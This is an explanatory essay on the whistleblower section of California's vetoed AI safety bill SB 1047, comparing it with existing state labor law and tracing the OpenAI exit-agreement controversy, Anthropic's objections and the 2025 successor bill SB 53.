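# The dispute over whistleblower protections in California's SB 1047

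## What SB 1047 promised employees, and what California law already said

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on companies training the most expensive AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups backed it from outside the Legislature as sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the trade associations against it. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California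 AI bill* (2024). The Senate passed an early version 32 to 1 on May 21. After several rounds of amendment, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 30 to 9 on August 29, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, according to the action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

Section 22607 of the bill would have protected people at AI developers who reported dangers or violations to the state. It failed when Governor Newsom vetoed the whole bill. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to regulating models by their size and cost, since smaller and more specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to applying strict standards to a large system regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He did not mention whistleblowers, retaliation or Section 22607. A California governor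 can strike spending items from a bill but not policy sections, so the veto is poor evidence of what Newsom thought about the whistleblower provisions.

### The terms and duties behind the section

Section 22607 depends on definitions earlier in the bill. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing. The definition also included any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. The "developer" was the person or company that did the training or the large-scale fine-tuning.

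"Critical harm" covered four kinds of event:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that causes mass casualties;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the conduct would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
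- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Section 22603 set out the developer's duties. Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, a plan for testing for and managing the risk of critical harm. The developer then had to follow that plan as written. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It also had to send the Attorney General a signed compliance statement every year and report any safety incident within 72 hours, and from 2026 it had to hire an outside auditor annually. Most of what the state would learn this way came from the developer or an auditor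 it paid, but an employee could also report the same facts.

### Reporting under Section 22607

Employees could report to the Attorney General, who would have enforced the rest of the bill, or to the Labor Commissioner, who already handles retaliation complaints in California. The section did not cover reports to journalists, legislators or federal agencies. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, describes a narrower draft that protected only reports to the Attorney General about a developer's failure to comply with the bill. The June version had the same two limits. Lawmakers widened the section over the summer, partly in response to OpenAI's exit agreements.

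The final text allowed employees to make a report on two grounds. The first was that the developer was out of compliance with Section 22603, for instance because it had skipped a test that its own protocol required. The second was that an AI model created an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm or materially helping someone else cause it, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". An engineer whose company had followed every step of its protocol could therefore still have gone to the state if she had good reason to think that the finished model could help someone build a biological weapon.

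The second ground also expressly extended to models that were not covered models. The summary at the head of the bill is narrower, referring only to risks from "the covered model". The extension also fits awkwardly with the bill's definition of critical harm, which was limited to harm caused or enabled by a covered model or its derivative. Had the bill become law, a court would have had to decide how any other model could pose a risk of critical harm. The drafters most likely meant the listed types of harm, whatever model caused or enabled them, since the reference to other models would otherwise have no effect.

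Under either ground, the employee needed "reasonable cause to believe" that the information pointed to a breach or a danger. The belief had to be reasonable given the facts the employee knew, but it did not have to be correct. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*, an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, Broad-Cavanagh (2024) likewise writes that an employee with good reason to suspect a violation would have been protected even if none had occurred.

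For reports that met this test, the section banned two things by developers and their contractors and subcontractors. First, they could not prevent an employee from making the report. This ban expressly covered "terms and conditions of employment" and attempts to enforce them, so a company could not rely on a gag clause or sue an employee for breaking one. Second, they could not retaliate, which in ordinary legal usage means firing, demoting or otherwise punishing someone for a report. Another clause forbade false or materially misleading statements about the safety and security protocol, but only if the statement already violated another state law.

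An employee harmed by a violation could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary order, such as one reinstating her while the case went on. (The text refers to violations of "this subdivision", the one about court orders, which contains no bans. The drafters presumably meant the subdivision before it.) The bill borrowed the procedure from Sections 1102.61 and 1102.62 of the Labor Code, in force since 2018. The court must consider the chilling effect on other employees as well as the harm to the petitioner, and it must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, according to Justia's *California Labor Code Section 1102.62* (2023). Before 2018 the employee had to show irreparable harm, a much harder test, according to Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017), a law firm's note for employers. The order can last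 until an agency or court decides the claim, and an appeal does not suspend it. The employer may still discipline or dismiss the employee for conduct unrelated to the claim, as FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* (2025) sets out.

The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could publish a complaint or a summary of it, or send it to the Governor, if they concluded that doing so would serve the public interest. Before publishing, they had to remove confidential material and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The second requirement matters because an accurate description of a dangerous capability might help someone exploit it.

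Developers also had to tell staff working on covered models about these rights. The bill specified two methods that would satisfy this requirement. A developer could post a notice in every workplace, give new hires an equivalent notice, and periodically give one to remote workers. Or it could send written notice to all employees at least once a year and make sure each of them acknowledged it.

The last major provision required every developer to provide a reasonable process for employees to report concerns to the company anonymously. Employees of its contractors and subcontractors working on covered models could use it too. Reports had to be made in good faith, meaning only that the person honestly believed what they reported, and they could cover more subjects than reports to the state. These included violations of Section 22603 or any other law, false or misleading statements about the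 protocol, and failures to disclose known risks to employees. At least once a month, the developer had to tell the person who made the report about the progress of its investigation and what it had done in response. It also had to keep the records for seven years and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors whom the report did not implicate.

Section 22606 let the Attorney General sue over a breach of Section 22607 "that would constitute a violation of the Labor Code" and recover the penalty set in Section 1102.5 of that code, up to $10,000 per employee for each violation. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal fees. By comparison, a violation of the bill that caused death, injury or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, carried a penalty of up to 10 percent of the computing cost of training the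 model, or about $10 million for a model just over the threshold. The section did not expressly let employees sue for damages themselves, but it preserved whatever rights they had under other laws, naming Section 1102.5 first.

### What Section 1102.5 already provided

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code is California's general whistleblower law. Liu's (2023) opinion for the California Supreme Court in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* traces how it grew. The Legislature enacted it in 1984 to protect employees who reported lawbreaking to the government. In 2003, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, lawmakers added protection for workers who refuse to take part in illegal acts, along with a $10,000 penalty. In 2013, they extended the law to reports employees make inside the company.

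The law covers employees in every industry. The version in force from January 1, 2024, reproduced in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), bars employers from retaliating against an employee for a protected report, or because they believe the employee has made or may make one. It also bars retaliation for a report made in a previous job or for being a relative of a whistleblower. These protections apply even if reporting problems is part of the employee's duties, which helps people who work in safety or compliance.

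The existing statute protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. SB 1047 used the same standard of belief, and a reasonable mistake does not remove the employee's protection. The existing statute does not list danger to the public as a separate ground for reporting.

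Under Section 1102.5, an employee may go to any government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may also testify before a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. As in Section 22607, the employer may not adopt or enforce any rule or policy that prevents such disclosures. But Section 1102.5 does not require a company to set up an anonymous channel or to report back to the person who complained.

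In the Kolla's case, a bartender at an Orange County nightclub told the owner that he had not paid her for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities. She complained to the Labor Commissioner, who investigated, proposed back pay, reinstatement and penalties, and sued when the club refused. Two lower courts rejected the whistleblower claim. The appeal court reasoned that telling a wrongdoer about his own wrongdoing discloses nothing new. The California Supreme Court disagreed in May 2023, holding that a report counts even if the recipient already knows of the violation. At an AI company, the same rule would protect an employee who complained of a violation to the manager responsible for it.

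Besides the penalty, an employee who wins can recover all the usual forms of tort damages, including punitive damages, according to Advocate Magazine's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers, notes that courts have also been able to award attorney's fees since 2020. Under wording that took effect in 2024, the penalty of up to $10,000 per employee for each violation goes to the employee who suffered the retaliation. SB 1047 used the same amount but would have sent penalties that the Attorney General collected to a state enforcement fund, and it is not obvious which rule would have governed. The fast-track court orders in Section 22607 come from this body of law, so employees with a claim under Section 1102.5 could already seek them.

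The burden of proof also favors the employee. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court confirmed that Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code governs these claims. The employee must show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report.

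Employers must also display a list of employees' whistleblower rights. On July 15, 2024, while SB 1047 was still before the Assembly, Newsom signed a law dealing with the Labor Commissioner's model version of that list, according to LegiPlex's *Assembly Bill No. 2299* (2024).

Section 1102.5 does not apply to employers' policies for keeping lawyer-client communications, physician-patient communications or "trade secret information" confidential, or to their actions against employees who violate that confidentiality. This exception could matter a good deal at an AI company. Section 22607 had no such exception for reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

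## OpenAI's exit agreements and the case for the bill

The bill already contained a narrower version of Section 22607 when reports appeared in May 2024 about the exit agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreements became the main example the bill's supporters used of an AI company silencing its employees, and lawmakers widened the section soon afterward.

### What OpenAI asked departing staff to sign

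The news site Vox published the first report on May 17. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Vox reporter Kelsey Piper had seen an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was likely worth millions of dollars.

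*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong from around the end of May, reproduces the agreement's main clauses. The employee promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The employee also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and accepted liability for all damages OpenAI might incur from a breach. The post estimates, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people may have signed. One signatory, however, commented that they had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed, and had since learned from legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable.

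Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, quit in early 2024 without signing the exit agreement. This put his equity at risk but left him free to criticize the company. He then told the *New York Times* that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that surpasses human intelligence, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* recounts.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologized for the clause and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", in a post quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A second Vox report cast some doubt on his claim not to have known. It included incorporation papers from April 2023 for the holding company that handled staff equity. According to Business Insider, the papers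 gave OpenAI near-arbitrary powers by Piper's account, and Altman had signed them, though he may not have read the terms.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that it also bound OpenAI. Former employees did not all get the same release. Some reported under the LessWrong post that OpenAI did not intend to enforce their agreement at all, while others were released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One of them noticed that he still could not admit the agreement had existed, and asked the company's permission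 before saying publicly that it had released him.

### How the affair reached the bill

On June 4, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that existing whistleblower laws fell short because they deal with illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated". They wanted AI companies to let staff warn regulators and the public despite their non-disclosure agreements, and to let current and former employees raise concerns anonymously with independent experts.

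The argument is correct about Section 1102.5, under which danger alone is not a ground for reporting. But the signers offered little evidence of actual dangers. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article, about Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine. It added that the signers' agreements with their employers may have forbidden them from saying more.

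In July the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law firm behind an anonymous complaint, lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
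- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to waive the payments that Congress intended as a reward for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, make the company tell past and current staff about their rights, and fine it for each improper agreement. The alleged consent rule comes closest of the four to the problem Section 22607 addressed, because it would have obstructed reports to the government as well as public criticism.

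Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint in a letter to Altman on August 1. Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures to government regulators". He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them.

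OpenAI said it already protected such reports. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company's policy covered employees who raised issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency". According to Senator Warren's office (2024), the company had made the same point to a group of senators on July 31, adding that it had opened an anonymous hotline in March and had voided the non-disparagement terms of all current and former employees. In a letter to Altman dated August 8, Warren's office asked which document would govern if the employee handbook conflicted with someone's contract. OpenAI could also rewrite its handbook whenever it liked, unlike a statute.

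The Right to Warn letter had an effect in Sacramento within two weeks. *SB 1047* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a June 18 hearing, opens with three paragraphs from the letter. The bill at that point still covered only reports to the Attorney General about noncompliance. By the letter's reasoning that was too narrow, since an employee still had to point to a broken rule. According to the analysis, Wiener committed to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee on expanding the whistleblower protections. The final text added the Labor Commissioner as a recipient of reports and, more importantly, the second ground for reporting, which required no broken rule.

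This expansion most likely came in the July 3 version. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two versions between the June hearing and August 19, dated June 20 and July 3, and the earlier one would have contained the committee's amendments. The Markup had already described the wider protections before the August amendments.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the committee, told The Markup that the protections were needed because people in the industry had reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She also said that protection "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI", because these systems might cause harms that nobody can yet predict. Only the second reason explains why the section had to grow. The June text already barred developers from preventing reports to the Attorney General, so the complaint about non-disclosure agreements mostly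 supported an existing rule.

OpenAI came out against the bill in August. On August 22, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, another former employee, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses in support of the bill. Their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) cites the exit agreements, a major security breach and the firing of a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They argued that employees would be the first to know if a developer was doing something seriously unsafe, and that the federal measures OpenAI preferred did nothing for whistleblowers. They conceded that none of the incidents had caused a catastrophe, but said this was because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. In September, after the Legislature had passed the bill, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter urging Newsom to approve it.

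### How much of the agreements Section 22607 would have reached

The bill would have left in place most of what made the exit agreements notorious. A lifelong promise not to criticize OpenAI in public could have stayed in force, because Section 22607 would have overridden a contract only for reports to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. It would not have covered a blog post, an interview with the *New York Times*, the Right to Warn letter or the complaint to the SEC.

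Saunders and Kokotajlo praised this limit for protecting legitimate intellectual property, since the bill covered disclosures only to government officials. That is a reasonable defense of the section, but the limit also made the ban on public criticism a poor example of what the section would fix. OpenAI's own retreat in May 2024 freed most former employees to speak. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots, according to Fortune (2025). Section 22607 would not have applied to such a brief.

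Section 22607 would have done more about confidentiality than about non-disparagement. In the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the signatory who had assumed that factual criticism was allowed called non-disclosure agreements a bigger obstacle than the non-disparagement clause. What employees see inside the company is usually confidential, so the clause matters only for criticism based on public information. A useful report to the Attorney General would nearly always contain inside information, such as test results or internal messages. The more likely obstacle is therefore a non-disclosure agreement, which Section 22607 would have overridden.

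California also already had a law on exit agreements, so Saunders and Kokotajlo overstated the gap when they wrote that OpenAI made its demands "in the absence of whistleblower protections". SB 331, the Silenced No More Act, took effect in 2022. According to *New California Employment Laws in 2022*, a summary by the law firm FBM, it extended an existing ban to separation agreements. The ban covers terms that stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. A forbidden term is unenforceable and may invalidate the whole agreement, according to Kronick (2021), another law firm's summary for employers. But SB 331 lets employers protect trade secrets and confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts. An employer could therefore bar employees from disclosing confidential information about a dangerous model if no law had been broken, so the Right to Warn argument applies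 here as well.

It is less clear whether Section 22607 would have protected people who had already left. The bill used the definition of "employee" in Section 1132.4 of the Labor Code and added corporate officers, along with contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on critical risks. It did not name former employees. A company could have argued that lawmakers would have listed former staff, as they did unpaid advisors, if they had meant to include them. It could also have argued that an exit agreement sets the terms for leaving a job, not the "terms and conditions of employment" that the section mentions.

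Both points have decent answers. OpenAI presented the agreements to departing employees, some of whom were presumably still on the payroll, and an unlawful gag does not obviously become lawful on an employee's last day. Equity is part of an employee's pay, so a threat to cancel it looks very much like a condition of employment. Bauer-Kahan's remarks also suggest that she had agreements like these in mind. A few extra words in the definition would have settled the matter. Without them, a court could well have sided with a former employee, but she would have had to accept the risk of losing before she reported anything, possibly with millions of dollars at stake.

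### The 2022 test in India

Kokotajlo told The Markup that if SB 1047 had been in force, it would have either prevented the violation behind his complaint about Bing or led an employee to report it promptly. In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of the search engine in India that ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released and its safety board had not yet approved. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee's report and press scrutiny, according to Senator Warren's office. Kokotajlo said the test reached a few thousand users.

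Microsoft's reversal makes the basic facts fairly solid, but the claim about the bill does not hold for 2022. Section 22607 applied only to developers of covered models and their contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models at the time had used about a tenth of the computing power needed to qualify. OpenAI therefore had no covered model in 2022 and was not a developer as the bill defined the term. The section also covered employees' reports of dangers from smaller models, but only if their company had trained a covered model or worked for a developer that had.

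Even if OpenAI had been training a covered model at the time, the bill's safety duties would not have applied to GPT-4, so releasing it without approval would not have counted as noncompliance. To be protected, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that GPT-4 posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The committee thought it "Possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm. A missed approval alone would not have given an employee reasonable cause, though worrying test results might have.

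The example would make a much stronger case for the bill if GPT-4 itself had been a covered model. If OpenAI's safety and security protocol had also required the board's approval, an employee could have reported the missing approval to the Attorney General without showing that anyone was in danger. OpenAI might have answered that a trial with a few thousand users counted as "reasonable evaluation", which the bill allowed before the full pre-release checks. Microsoft's engineers would probably have had no protection unless Microsoft also counted as a developer or as OpenAI's contractor.

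On those assumptions, Kokotajlo was right that an employee could have reported the test with legal protection. The bill might also have prevented the test, but that depends on how much the people in charge would have feared a report. Section 1102.5 would have given the same employee little protection in 2022, because skipping a company's internal safety review was not in itself illegal.

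## The objections: repetition, breadth and contractors

Opponents of SB 1047 hardly mentioned its whistleblower protections, Section 22607. In August 2024, The Markup found that the big technology companies had said little about them, even in the long letters that Meta, Microsoft and Google sent to lawmakers. Google declined to comment on the protections, and Meta declined to make its California policy lead available. In an April 2024 article about its opposition letter, the California Chamber of Commerce picked out four other concerns: liability for what other people do with open-source models, vague rules on reporting incidents, a new regulator with an unclear remit, and harsh penalties. The opponents whom the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in June raised similar points and did not mention whistleblowers.

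None of these documents contains the objection that the whistleblower section repeats existing labor law. They are summaries and excerpts, so a full letter may well include it, but it was clearly not a leading reason to oppose the bill. The closest is a phrase in a letter from the AI developer Anthropic, whose main complaint about the section was nearly the opposite.

### Anthropic's two letters

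On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of changes. It listed "labor law provisions unnecessary to achieve the bill's core safety aims" among the provisions that it thought did little to prevent catastrophes. This objection is different from redundancy, since a new rule can still do nothing for safety. Anthropic also said that whistleblower protections "make sense" but that the wording of Section 22607 was "too broad".

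Anthropic asked for two changes. The first was to protect only reports about false statements or about a company's failure to follow its own safety and security protocol. Anthropic feared that under broader protections, employees might make spurious reports that leaked intellectual property or disrupted companies for reasons "unrelated or very tenuously related to catastrophic risk". The proposal followed from its wider plan for the bill, under which the state would mostly stop policing safety measures in advance and instead hold companies liable after a catastrophe. Rules against false statements would be among the few the state could still enforce before any harm occurred, so Anthropic wanted whistleblowers to help enforce them.

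This reasoning does not cover reports of imminent risks. Anthropic's plan also let the state act in advance against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", but its list of protected reports left them out. If an employee knew of such a risk, but not of any false statement or breach of the protocol, Anthropic's version of the section would not have protected the employee for telling the Attorney General, who could have acted on the information.

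The second change was to delete every whistleblower requirement that mentioned contractors or subcontractors. Anthropic said these words seemed to include "anything from data labelers to food vendors" and could cover thousands or even hundreds of thousands of people. It wanted the bill to focus on developers' direct employees, and pointed out that existing protections in the Labor Code "only extend to employees".

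Lawmakers accepted many of Anthropic's other proposals in August. On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs. In that letter, Anthropic (2024) still listed "overly expansive whistleblower protections that are subject to abuse" among the problems lawmakers had not addressed. But it grouped them under miscellaneous issues with the short deadline for reporting incidents, and expected the burden to be manageable if state officials used good judgment.

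### Testing the charge of repetition

Suppose an engineer employed by a developer learns either that the company skipped a test its protocol required, or that a model still in the lab could help someone build a biological weapon, although the company has broken no law. She can tell the Attorney General or her manager. If the bill's safety duties were in force and she had reasonable cause for her belief, the two laws would have treated her as follows.

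| Her report | Section 1102.5 alone | Section 22607 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped test, to the Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Dangerous model, to the Attorney General | Not protected | Protected |
| Skipped test, to her manager | Protected | Not protected |
| Dangerous model, to her manager | Not protected | Not protected |

The bill itself would have created the overlap in the first row. Section 22603 would have required the company to follow its own protocol, so skipping the test would have become a violation that employees could already report under Section 1102.5. If lawmakers had deleted the bill's ground for reporting noncompliance, the engineer would therefore have kept most of her protection.

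She would have lost some protection for disclosing trade secrets, though, because only Section 1102.5 excludes them from its protection, and a company could plausibly claim that test results for an unreleased model are a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from trade secret liability if they confidentially tell a government official about a suspected violation of law, but it does not stop an employer from firing them.

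Section 22607 added most in the second row, although less than its wording suggests. Because the bill banned the release of dangerous covered models, selling access to one would have been a violation, and Section 1102.5 would have protected an employee who reported it. The separate ground for reporting danger mattered for models still in training or testing and for models too small to be covered. It may also have applied to other companies' models, since the California Legislature wrote "an artificial intelligence model" without specifying who built it. And it would have spared the engineer from working out whether the danger she saw also broke the law.

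The bill's penalties were weakest where its protection was new, for people who reported dangers that broke no law. The $10,000 penalty applied only to breaches that would also violate the Labor Code, and firing someone for such a report would not appear to violate Section 1102.5. The bill's other remedies would still have applied, but the fixed penalty was mostly available where existing law already provided one.

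Most employees would probably tell a manager first, but Section 22607 protected only reports to the state. An engineer who warned her manager of a danger that broke no law would have had no protection under either section. The anonymous internal channel would not have filled this gap, because developers did not have to accept reports of such dangers through it. The text also mentions "protections against retaliation" for people who use the channel but does not specify them. The engineer would have been safer going straight to the state than telling her manager, which is unlikely to be what lawmakers or companies wanted.

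The section can be both redundant and too broad only if the two objections apply to different parts of it. The redundancy objection mostly fits the ground for reporting noncompliance, so the breadth objection has to rest on the ground for reporting danger, the internal channel or the treatment of contractors. Anthropic's first proposed amendment would have kept the part that overlapped with Section 1102.5 and removed the rest. Under it, companies would have had a legal duty to follow their protocols and tell the truth about them, so Section 1102.5 would already have protected employees who reported breaches of either duty. If lawmakers had adopted the amendment, the redundancy objection would have been much stronger.

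### Whether the section was too broad

The fear of leaks is hard to reconcile with the limits on who could receive a report and what the state could publish. The state itself might still have failed to keep a secret, but the bill already created that risk by giving the Attorney General access to developers' unredacted protocols and audit reports.

Abuse is a more serious worry. An employee who expected to lose her job could send the Attorney General a thin report about a small model, then claim that her dismissal was retaliation. The company might well win, but it would have to fight the case and possibly keep employing her until it ended. However, employees in every industry can already try this under Section 1102.5 by alleging a violation of almost any law. To use the bill's ground for reporting danger, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable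 risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, which would be difficult to allege plausibly.

SB 1047 was also not unusual in protecting people who report dangers that break no law. The California Whistleblower Protection Act already protects state employees who report a condition that threatens public health or safety, if they act in good faith and want to see it fixed, according to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis for a July 2 hearing. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's 2025 law by the legal research group LawAI, describes a similar rule in New York. That rule can apply to significant harm to a single person, a far lower threshold than SB 1047's.

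Anthropic's objection to reports unrelated to catastrophe is most convincing for the internal channel. The channel accepted reports of any violation of law, so a report about overtime pay or a building permit would have required the same updates, record-keeping and reports to directors as one about a skipped safety test. The cost would have been small for a company that could spend $100 million training a model, but handling such reports had little to do with the bill's purpose. Lawmakers could have limited the channel to critical harm, breaches of the bill and false statements about the protocol.

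### Which firms had to comply

Anthropic's objection about contractors combined two issues that the bill covered in separate definitions. The definition of "contractor or subcontractor" determined which firms, besides the developer, had to let people report and could not punish them for it. The definition of "employee" determined who could claim protection.

The bill took its definition of a contractor from Section 1777.1 of the Labor Code, which lets the state bar firms from public works projects for serious violations of the rules. That section defines a contractor as a firm, corporation, partnership or association, along with certain managers and officers responsible for it. Any firm that has a contract with the developer would qualify, whatever work it does. This includes a staffing firm that supplies data labelers and a caterer that runs the office canteen, so Anthropic was right about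 food vendors.

The inclusion of contractors was a substantial problem in July. According to the Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill then required contractors and subcontractors, as well as developers, to notify staff working on covered models of their rights and to run an anonymous reporting process. Read literally, it would have required a developer's caterer to set up its own system for taking reports about AI safety. The final text put both duties on the developer alone. The caterer would still have had to let its employees report to the state and refrain from retaliating, but this would have burdened only a firm that wanted to block reports or retaliate. The change met the strongest part of Anthropic's objection, although the section still covered contractors.

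There was also a good reason to keep contractors bound by Section 22607. A developer that could not punish a data labeler itself might ask the staffing firm to do it. Section 1102.5 would stop the firm, as her employer, from firing her for reporting a violation of law. But if she had reported only a danger, she would have needed Section 22607 to bind the firm too.

### Which people the section protected

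The bill took its basic definition of an employee from Section 1132.4 of the Labor Code, which is in a chapter on professional strikebreakers. That definition covers anyone who works for wages or a salary under an express or implied employment contract. Anyone else counted as an employee only if they fit one of the groups the bill added, such as contractors who worked on critical risks.

The data labeler meets the basic definition because the staffing firm employs her. Section 22607 also referred to "an employee" without requiring the developer to be her employer, so it would have applied if the developer had her taken off the project for making a report. But Anthropic's figure of hundreds of thousands of people probably overstates how many labelers could have used the section. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower law applies only to people whose employment contracts fall under California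 law, and many data labelers work abroad.

The caterer's cook is also an employee. She would rarely have reasonable cause to believe anything about a model's risks, so covering her would have made little practical difference. But if she overheard two engineers agreeing to hide a failed safety test, it is hard to see why her employer should be free to fire her for telling the Attorney General.

The bill's protection for independent safety testers was less clear. A freelancer whom a developer paid to look for dangerous capabilities in a new model would have had no employment contract, so she would have relied on the bill's added language about contractors. But the bill defined "contractor" by reference to Section 1777.1, which describes firms. Read literally, it protected a testing company but not necessarily an individual tester. A court might have treated her as a firm of one, or reasoned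 that lawmakers would not protect unpaid advisors while leaving out paid ones. She would probably have won, but the drafting was careless. The literal reading was sensible in one respect, since it would have barred a developer from dropping a testing company for warning the state.

Anthropic's statement that the Labor Code protects only employees is correct as far as Section 1102.5 goes, and LawAI reads the law the same way. But a company cannot turn an employee into a contractor just by calling her one. Since 2020, California has generally used the "ABC test" to decide who is an employee under the Labor Code. A worker is an employee unless the company that hires her proves all of the following:

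- she is free from its control and direction in doing the work;
- the work is outside the usual course of its business;
- she customarily works in an independent trade or business of the same kind.

An AI developer that hired someone to test its models would struggle to meet the second condition, because testing is a normal part of developing models and SB 1047 would have made it a legal duty. Some people whom developers call contractors may therefore already be protected by Section 1102.5. LawAI, however, suggests only that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could make this argument in court.

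The ABC test also has exceptions, including one for genuine contracts between businesses. When an exception applies, courts use an older test that depends mainly on how much control the company has over the work. A tester with her own company, several clients and her own methods would probably not count as an employee of any developer she worked for. Section 1102.5 would then not protect her from those developers, even if she reported a clear violation of law.

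SB 1047's contractor language offered a freelance tester protection that she could not get elsewhere in the Labor Code. She is well placed to notice a danger, since AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic's second amendment would have excluded her along with the food vendors. A narrower amendment could have excluded only the vendors, because the bill's definition of an employee already singled out contractors who worked on critical risks. The law that California enacted in 2025 doesn't cover contractors, so a freelance tester would have to convince a court that she is really an employee, probably after losing the work.

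## What California enacted in 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate the most advanced AI models. While they worked, Wiener introduced a much smaller bill, SB 53. Its March 2025 version contained little besides whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. It left out SB 1047's testing requirements, audits and limits on releasing models.

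### How the bill grew while the protections shrank

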